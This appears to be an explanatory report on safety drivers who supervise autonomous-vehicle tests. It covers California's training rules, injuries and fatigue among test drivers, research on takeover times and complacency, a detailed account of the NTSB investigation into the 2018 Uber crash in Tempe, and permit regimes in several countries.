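| Criminal background check | At least three years back | No requirement |
| Drug tests | Before selection, then at random or on suspicion | Heavy goods vehicles only |
| Exams | Written and practical, at several stages | No requirement |
| Fault-injection training | On a closed course or in a simulator | No requirement |
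| Second crew member | In early testing | No requirement |
| Breaks and hours | 15 minutes every two hours; company sets the maximum hours | Heavy goods vehicles only |
| Cabin monitoring | Some form of monitoring and recording | No requirement |
| Briefing and debriefing | Briefing at least daily; debriefing after each trip or shift | No requirement |

Section 227.32 requires safety drivers to obey the Vehicle Code whether or not the self-driving system is on, so the state's ban on holding a phone while driving applies to them too.

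The largest omission concerns fatigue. The state applies truckers' hours-of-service rules to safety drivers in heavy vehicles that carry goods, but these sections don't limit the hours someone can spend supervising a robotaxi. Section 227.38 requires companies that use remote drivers, who operate a vehicle from elsewhere, to describe how they assess and reduce the risk of those drivers' fatigue, but the rules for safety drivers have no such requirement.

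### Working conditions

California lets companies use contractors as safety drivers, and Waymo has long relied on outside firms. Claims Journal (2020) described its use of the staffing company Adecco and the transport operator Transdev. Adecco said that feedback from its workers had been "largely positive". Transdev had faced several strikes in its American public transport business, including a week-long one in Phoenix in 2015 over pay, benefits and bathroom breaks. Its North American chief executive promised a workplace focused on safety and "employee engagement". When one company develops the software and another employs the safety drivers, drivers' complaints about long hours and about the car may go to different managers.

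Transdev still employs Waymo's testers and reported 11 injuries among them in 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. The figure comes from federal workplace-safety data that TechCrunch obtained. The data include at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026). One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car braked hard for children in its path. In another case, a fast-turning steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the system had detected something that was not there.

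These figures show that the safety driver's job carries a physical risk that neither the consortium's guidance nor California's training rules address. Drivers have to keep their hands near a wheel that can turn suddenly. The figures can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because they don't include the number of drivers or the hours they worked.

In a lawsuit against Tesla, Javier Medrano, who managed its test fleet in Houston, alleges that test drivers worked an average of 60 to 80 hours a week and stayed on call at weekends, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*. By comparison, federal rules bar truck drivers from driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight. Medrano also says that Tesla increased the number of vehicles and operators he supervised from 15 to 38, across three shifts, although its own limit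 was 15 operators per manager.

One of the test cars hit a member of the public at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025. Medrano says he was so short of sleep that he gave unsafe guidance over the phone and later could not remember the call. Tesla dismissed him on 1 May. According to the complaint, the director of its Autopilot programme blamed him for failing to delegate, and Tesla then promoted one of his subordinates and brought in two more team leads. These are Medrano's claims in a dismissal case that no court has decided, and Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment.

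Fatigue among safety drivers was already a concern in 2018, when Waymo put them back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes. For about a year before that, they had generally sat in the passenger or back seat. Efrati (2018), in *Waymo's Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and 'Driver Fatigue'*, linked the decision to safety concerns.

Safety operators in Singapore interviewed by CNA in September 2026 rejected the idea that they "sit there and do nothing". Their jobs will probably last longer than those of test drivers elsewhere, because the government plans to keep them aboard after the shuttles start charging fares. Grab has said its expansion will create hundreds of autonomous-vehicle jobs for local workers, CNA reported.

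## How well a safety driver can catch the system's errors

Whether a safety driver catches an error depends on how much time they have to react and whether they were expecting one. Researchers have often measured reaction times. The effect of expectation is harder to study because, on a mature system, the errors that matter may come months apart.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose Ruth is supervising a test car travelling at 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second) when a man steps out from between parked vans and freezes in her lane, about 47 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Ruth has to see him, realize that the car is not slowing down, decide what to do, move her foot to the brake and stop the car.

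A safety driver has to infer what the software will do from how the car is moving, a step that someone driving by hand can skip because they know whether they have pressed the brake.

Suppose 1.5 seconds pass between the moment Ruth starts to react and the moment the brakes take hold. The car covers 23.5 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs another 17.5 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). That uses 41 of the 47 metres. The car would cover the remaining six in under 0.4 seconds, so Ruth can wait only that long to see whether the system will brake.

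Ruth would learn very little by waiting. To stop comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, the system would need about 41 metres, so it would start braking about 0.4 seconds after the man appeared. Until then, the car would move the same way whether it was about to stop or had failed to detect him. If Ruth waited a full second to be sure, the car would hit him at about 26 miles per hour.

A safety driver's margin, or how long she can wait before reacting and still stop in time, is the time to the hazard, minus her reaction time, minus the car's speed divided by twice its deceleration. She could wait 0.7 seconds at 25 miles per hour, but less than a tenth of a second at 45, the top speed in Nuro's driverless permit.

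Ruth can keep a safety margin by braking early when she is in doubt, but an unnecessary takeover can itself cause a crash, as one probably did at Edgedale Plains.

### How long people take

Ruth's 1.5 seconds is fairly quick. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Researchers timed how long people in automated cars, nearly always simulated ones, took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a hazard gave them reason to take over. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Under Level 2 automation, the average was 2.14 seconds. If Ruth took that long, the car would hit the man at about 17 miles per hour.

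A safety driver might do better or worse than these participants, who had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that made people keep a hand on the wheel, and a safety driver with hands close to the wheel should be quicker. But people in an experiment have good reason to expect something to happen soon, while Ruth may not have had an urgent takeover for months. Participants were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and those who could anticipate the request responded about half a second sooner.

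Zhang and colleagues also could not include drowsiness or time spent in automated mode in their meta-analysis, because many of the papers lacked that data. Both matter a great deal to someone on an eight-hour shift. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers account for much of the risk. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a long average takeover time also had widely varying times. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical takeovers, and therefore argued that researchers should report the whole distribution.

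The danger does not end when the driver touches a control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using Level 2 features on real roads. It measures danger by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. In roughly a quarter of the 2,031 cases, the conflict had not ended after five seconds.

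Some of this is physics, since brakes take time to match the car's speed to that of the vehicle ahead. But the drivers also braked more gently than Ruth does in the example. Reviewers picked out 323 cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. Peak braking was no more than about 3.3 metres per second squared in half of them, and exceeded 5 in only 17%. Many of these drivers may not have needed to brake harder, and safety drivers may do better because they practise emergency manoeuvres on a closed course. The data also don't measure how often people miss a hazard, because a driver who never notices the danger doesn't take over, and so nothing is recorded.

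Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over from an assisted car, then used it to predict how a person would have handled the second before the takeover. The faster the car was closing the gap compared with that prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over. The effect was consistent, but it improved forecasts of takeovers only slightly. Drivers may realize that the car is not responding by comparing it with what they would do themselves. If so, software that habitually brakes later than people do would make its failures harder to spot.

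### Watching without expecting an error

People with nothing else to do are poor at vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long stretch of watching. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness to take over, cites evidence that long passive monitoring lowers vigilance, slows takeovers and raises the risk of a crash when the automation fails. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), an experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity on a test track, found greater fatigue and mental underload under Level 3 automation.

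Supervising also changes how people respond to hazards they do notice. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

Drivers can miss a system's errors even when they are not tired and are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars in which 106 drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and that they had to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes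 on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. The drivers expected the car to deal with it. Researchers use the term complacency for the general tendency to trust automation more and check it less the longer it works well.

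The 28% may not apply directly to safety drivers. With 76 drivers, the true share could lie between about 19% and 39%. The figure combines results for the car and the bag, and some drivers may have judged that the bag was not worth braking for. The participants were not professional safety drivers, whose employers look for people who expect the system to fail. The experimenters also made the scene difficult by keeping the obstacle hidden until late.

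The finding that instructions were not enough is harder to dismiss, because much of a safety driver's preparation consists of instructions. Fault-injection training instead lets trainees feel the car fail to brake on a closed course, which gives them some experience of failure to weigh against all the hours in which it braked correctly. The one-second gain at a second takeover suggests that such experience helps, but those experiments covered one or two sessions, and a safety driver may go months between refreshers.

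Software updates can also leave a professional safety driver with wrong expectations of the car. If the previous release always yielded at a certain junction, the driver will expect the new one to yield there too. A morning briefing about the change may not fully correct that expectation after weeks of watching the car behave well.

### Evidence from professional safety drivers

Waymo has published the most useful data on professional safety drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 miles without them. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car and nearby road users would otherwise have done.

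In 27 cases the simulation ended in contact with another road user, so the operators appear to have prevented roughly one contact every 226,000 miles. Five of the simulated contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, there would have been no contact even if the operator had not taken over, which implies over 27,000 takeovers in total. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety.

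The cars also had 20 real contacts, one of them in a car with nobody at the wheel. Counting all 20 as dangerous situations the operators missed, alongside the 27, would give a miss rate of over 40%, which is too high. In two of the 20, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation indicated a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover. An operator could have done little about most of the other 18. Fourteen were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo, often while it was stopped at a light. In one, another driver ran a red light, and in the remaining three somebody changed lanes into the car, reversed into it, or walked or cycled into its side.

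The record is therefore consistent with very good supervision but can't prove it. Even if we count none of the real contacts as a miss, 27 catches in a row would still be consistent with a driver who misses as many as one dangerous situation in ten. The data also come from the company, and the outcomes of the 27 cases depend on its models of how other people brake and swerve.

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 professional safety drivers about how they cope with defective algorithms and with bearing the risk of the tests. Interviews can show how drivers learn where a system is weak, but not how often they catch its errors.

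### Why a better system can be less safe to supervise

The risk of supervised testing depends on the system and the driver together. Call an error dangerous if it would cause a crash unless somebody stepped in. Then:

*crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share of those errors the driver misses*

Improving a self-driving system can make testing it more dangerous, because a safety driver who sees fewer errors may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99.9% of them. The driver misses one error in 1,000, so the car crashes once per million miles. Engineers then improve the system until it makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, but the driver now catches only 98%. One error in 50 gets through, and the car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

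At an average city speed of 20 miles per hour, the first system makes a dangerous error about every 50 hours. The second makes one every 500 hours, or about once every four months for someone who supervises six hours a day.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that a safety case for road testing must account for both the system's expected failures and how well human supervisors handle them. According to Philip Koopman, the driver stays alert while the system errs fairly often, and the main risks are a clumsy response and eventual fatigue. As the system develops and errors become infrequent, the driver's attention drifts, but the system still fails often enough to be dangerous. Koopman calls this stage the "valley of degraded supervision". It ends when errors become so rare that even an inattentive driver does little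 harm, or when the system can detect its own failures early enough to warn the driver.

The table continues the example with invented figures for two later stages.

| Miles between dangerous errors | Share the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 3,300,000 |

Koopman concludes that companies should supervise a system more strictly as it goes from poor to middling. The industry consortium's guidance, however, allows them to reduce supervision by dropping the second crew member once the early tests are over.

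The multiplication is hard to dispute, but whether a real test programme passes through a valley depends on how fast the share of errors the driver misses rises as the system improves. A system that makes a tenth as many errors is still safer to test if that share rises less than tenfold, but in the example it rises twentyfold. Koopman plotted his curves from hypothetical data. The experiments support the idea that drivers miss a larger share as systems improve, but they don't show how much larger, because they did not follow the same drivers as a system's error rate fell. Victor's 28% cannot be the usual rate for professionals, at least on a system like the first one in the example, because a car that made one dangerous error every 1,000 miles would then crash about every 3,600 miles.

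The formula also treats all errors alike, but the missed share can rise when the mix of errors changes, even if the driver is just as attentive. Suppose nine out of ten dangerous errors are slow drifts out of the lane, which the driver always catches, and the tenth is a sudden swerve, which the driver misses 1% of the time. The driver then misses 0.1% of all dangerous errors. If engineers eliminate the drifts, the error rate falls tenfold and the missed share rises to 1%, so the crash rate stays at one per million miles. A company that saw its missed share rise would need to know which errors remained before blaming the driver.

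The equation also omits unnecessary takeovers. If a driver takes over needlessly every 100 miles and one in 10,000 of those takeovers causes a crash, that adds one crash per million miles, as many as missed errors cause in the first row of the table. A driver who takes over more readily to avoid missing errors could therefore increase the total number of crashes.

Companies could in principle measure the share of dangerous errors that safety drivers miss, but it takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that drivers catch at least 98% of these errors, a company needs them to catch about 150 in a row. At one error per 10,000 miles, that takes 1.5 million miles. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 errors, or 3 million miles for the less mature system, which makes one error per 1,000 miles. Large fleets cover such distances, but their software changes many times in the process.

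### Do monitoring, alerts and a second person help?

Cabin cameras are good at catching the worst lapses. In the meta-analysis, people whose eyes were closed before the takeover needed 1.19 seconds longer than alert people, though only a few studies tested this. People holding a device needed 1.33 seconds longer. At 35 miles per hour, Ruth's car would travel about 20 metres during either delay, far more than her margin. A live warning that wakes a driver or stops one from looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was doing, therefore gives the driver considerably more time to react.

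In Victor's experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but some drivers still hit an obstacle they were looking at. A camera can measure where a driver is looking but not whether the driver expects the car to brake. A fleet manager who sees perfect gaze scores on every shift can therefore rule out sleep and phone use, but not much else.

To manage fatigue among its test drivers, Waymo combines real-time checks of vigilance with education, reporting by drivers, ways of keeping them engaged and schedules that adapt, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022). In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Francesca Favarò, who leads Waymo's work on safety research and best practices, said that cameras can help but that technology alone isn't the solution. Waymo bases its programme on research, existing practice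 and its own experience. That is a reasonable basis, but a trial comparing the errors that drivers catch with and without the programme would provide stronger evidence.

Drivers react faster when the system alerts them. In the meta-analysis, a takeover request shortened participants' reaction times by about 0.6 seconds on average, and they reacted about 1.4 seconds faster to sounds or vibrations than to a purely visual signal, though again in only a few studies. Ruth's car travels nine metres in 0.6 seconds.

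An alert depends on something in the car detecting the problem, and the errors a safety driver most needs to catch are often those the system has not detected. In about 30% of the rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou's reviewers examined, the recorded signals did not include the vehicle visible on video, showed it late or did not match it. Any alert that relied on the same signals could have come late or not at all. A separate warning system with its own sensors would avoid some of these failures. Wang and Zhou also suggest assessing whether the car should add braking force after the driver takes over, since drivers may brake too gently at first.

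Evidence for a second crew member is mostly indirect, since the experiments tested one person at a time. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested conversation as a remedy for passive fatigue in people riding monotonous laps of a test track under Level 3 automation. Towards the end, a conversational agent spent two minutes prompting them to describe the road and their surroundings. The researchers told participants not to chat with the safety driver aboard, because conversation could have distorted the fatigue measurements. A colleague in the passenger seat provides similar conversation all day, though not all of it will be about the road.

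The colleague can also help with the step that Ruth finds hardest by telling her what is missing from the system's display. This helps with hazards that build up over five or ten seconds, but it would not help with the man between the vans, because saying "pedestrian, not detected" takes longer than the 0.4 seconds Ruth has to spare.

Some researchers would rather have the person drive and the computer supervise. De Winter, a co-author of the meta-analysis, and colleagues at Delft University of Technology consider humans "likely inadequate" for supervising today's driving automation. In a simulator with 91 participants, they compared human supervision with an arrangement in which the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. The second arrangement may suit cars sold to the public, but a company can't use it to test how its software drives,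 because the person would do most of the driving.

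## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel, with a television show streaming on her phone. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigation took 20 months.

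The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the speed limit was 45 miles per hour. Herzberg was crossing from the median, where decorative brickwork looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet further on.

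### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, detected her less than half a second later.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Classifies Herzberg as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
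| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
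| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path; one-second delay before any braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Delay ends; alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Switches off as the operator steers | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed slightly, mainly because it was approaching a right turn. Some older accounts give slightly different figures, such as 1.3 seconds before impact for when the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. These figures come from the Board's preliminary findings, which Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* summarizes.

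The changing classifications affected how the software predicted Herzberg's movement. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background paper to the investigation, the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Without those positions it could not tell which way the object was moving, and it usually treated the object as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software also took into account how such objects normally move, and vehicles and bicycles normally travel along a lane. For about four seconds, it therefore predicted either that Herzberg was standing still or that she was moving along the next lane, while she was walking across the road.

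Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. By default, the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their movement, and only if their classification held steady. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It used motorized dummies to train its operators for this, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

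The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but could not avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If an emergency required more, the system waited one second before responding. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave her no alert. If hard braking could not prevent the crash after the delay, the car would sound an alarm and slow gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

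The delay probably mattered less than the braking limits. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 31 miles per hour. If braking could have built up four times as fast, as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 miles per hour. The car could have stopped comfortably only if it had started braking within roughly two seconds of the radar detecting her, well before the delay began.

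### Where the operator was looking

A camera facing Vasquez showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but streaming records show that a television show was playing on her account from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, a minute after the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that operators used to log events. The tablet recorded no input from her at that point and displayed nothing that required it.

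Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so 637 feet probably overstates how far away Vasquez could have seen Herzberg, but it is more than twice the distance an attentive operator would have needed.

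An attentive operator might not have noticed Herzberg until the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the collision. The Board calculated that she could then have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. It seems to have subtracted the time a full stop takes from the time remaining, which is too strict, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed. The same arithmetic as in Ruth's case gives her about 2.6 seconds. That is about half a second more than the Level 2 average in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, so a typical attentive driver would have stopped with a little to spare, and a slower one would at least have hit Herzberg at a lower speed. The Board therefore seems right that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

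Little in Vasquez's paperwork would have worried an employer. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She had four traffic violations in ten years, the latest for speeding in 2016. The Board ruled out fatigue, and a police specialist who examined her at the scene found no reason to test her for drugs.

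### The safeguards Uber had removed or neglected

Until the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, and the one in the passenger seat logged events on a laptop. Uber then had the driver do both jobs. It said a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The Board concluded that the change removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. The change also removed the person most likely to notice an operator using a phone. Uber had encouraged its operators to report colleagues who broke safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car.

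The same autumn, Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars. Vasquez had picked up numerous Uber customers before then, the last in October 2017. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* describes them as paying customers, though the final report says the rides were free.

Uber banned phones at the wheel and repeated the rule on posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe, but it rarely checked whether operators obeyed. Managers could watch the recordings from the cabin cameras, but they usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal.

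The Volvo's factory system warned of collisions and braked automatically for pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever it took over the driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, varying Herzberg's speed and angle in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 simulations, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash on a track with a standard Volvo and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

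Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people and had a technical team working on system safety, but it had no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. The group had no fatigue policy beyond a reminder to supervisors. It applied its drug-testing policy unevenly and never tested Vasquez, even after the crash.

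Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. An order the governor signed on 1 March 2018 required a written safety statement, but only from companies running cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator aboard, so it never had to submit anything. The state in effect treated having a safety driver as a sufficient safeguard and did not ask how companies supervised their drivers.

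### Probable cause and contributing factors

The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors at Uber were inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with their complacency, all of which the Board attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which the Board thought had "possibly" affected her judgement.

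The software's failure to recognize Herzberg is not on either list. The Board expected a system under development to make errors, so it judged the danger by the system's safeguards. That is a sensible approach to testing, but it means the probable cause explains little about what went wrong technically.

The Board also described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but that explanation fits the evidence less well. The show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not drift into watching it during the trip. She may have learned from her 73 earlier laps that the car could drive without her help, as the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested in a separate statement. She may also have ignored a rule that nobody enforced. A live cabin camera would have addressed either problem.

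### What one crash can establish

The crash shows that a safety driver with the right licence, training and rest can stop supervising the car for long stretches without her employer noticing. The 18 other cases of phone use suggest that the problem at Uber went beyond one driver, though Uber checked too rarely for anyone to estimate how common phone use was.

The crash also exposed a flaw in the test programme's design that did not depend on who was driving. Uber's engineers had set up the system to hold back braking in emergencies because they expected the operator to act, but the company's managers had made her less likely to do so. Other companies can learn from this flaw without knowing how often such crashes would happen.

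One death gives almost no information about the death rate, because a single event is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed one to more than five times as high. The crash also does not show how well supervision works elsewhere. The record that Schwall and colleagues published for Waymo, from the same metropolitan area a year later, looks much better.

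The crash also can't show how much each missing safeguard mattered. Volvo's simulation and Thatcham's track test are fairly good evidence that automatic braking would have helped. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have stopped Vasquez from watching a show on her phone for 40 minutes, but nobody can simulate that, and the Board had no experiment to support it.

### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

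Uber stopped all its public-road testing the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later, and Uber closed the Tempe operation in May. The company conducted its own review and commissioned an outside one. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and without passengers.

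Uber now put two people in every car and limited each to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The previous limit had been ten hours. A new cabin camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Operators had to pass at least 30 hours of new training, and Uber began testing them for drugs, as its policy had always required. It also moved safety staff from the operations department to a separate one, led by a new hire with long experience in safety management.

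Uber also changed the software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer waited a second before braking in an emergency. The car would now brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash. Volvo's braking system stayed on, after Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and the two companies agreed which system would take priority.

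In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the September 2018 version of Uber's software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence about the software's general ability, since engineers had spent months studying that scene. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but its cars were driving at 25 miles per hour or less, and false alarms are probably easier to avoid at that speed.

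The Board thought the organizational changes might bring the most lasting benefit. Uber was still building a formal safety management system and expected this to take four or five years.

### The Board's recommendations

The Board made six recommendations. It has no power to enforce them.

| Recipient | What the Board asked for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and evaluate each one, including how the company monitors its operators | Both recommendations open |
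| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and operator inattention, and have experts review it before issuing a permit | No closing date listed for either |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the same measures | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving group | Finish its safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

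The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing dates, and NHTSA itself lists the two recommendations it received as open. The Board can close a recommendation that the recipient has rejected or that no longer applies, so a closed recommendation was not necessarily adopted. Another developer has acquired Uber's self-driving group, and the Board's page does not show whether anyone finished the safety management system.

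The open recommendations to NHTSA matter most, because they would apply in every state. When the Board reported in 2019, only 16 companies had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. According to the Board's page, the assessments are still voluntary, NHTSA does not evaluate them, and many lack meaningful safety information.

The crash had a more direct effect in Pennsylvania, where Uber had also been testing. The state published testing guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. The guidance called for a second operator, or enhanced training for a single one, in tests above 25 miles per hour. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had done so by the time of the Board's report.

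### The criminal case

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF (2019). The Board's findings about Uber had no bearing on legal liability because the Board does not assign fault and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

Vasquez was the only person to face charges. In September 2020, two and a half years after the crash, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the court to reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article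 from the Arizona State Law Journal.

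## Permits and legal conditions for road testing

When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona required no permit for a self-driving car with someone at the wheel, and it still requires none. California requires a permit. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it calls "the most comprehensive AV regulations in the nation" in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

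| Place | To test with a safety driver | To test with the driver's seat empty |
|---|---|---|
| California | State permit, with a safety case | Second permit, after 50,000 miles with a safety driver (500,000 for heavy trucks) |
| Texas | No permit | State authorization for commercial trips |
| Arizona | No permit | Written statement and a plan for the police |
| Britain | No permit, if the trial meets basic conditions | A remote operator may replace the safety driver |
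| Germany | Federal testing permit | Same permit, with a supervisor on site |
| China | City or provincial approval after closed-course tests | Further local approval |
| Singapore | Approval from the Land Transport Authority after a closed-course test | Further approval |

### Which cars need a permit in California

Uber tested cars in Arizona partly because of a dispute with California over what counts as autonomous. In December 2016 the company put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that California's rules did not apply, because a person had to monitor the cars the whole time. Within about a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona.

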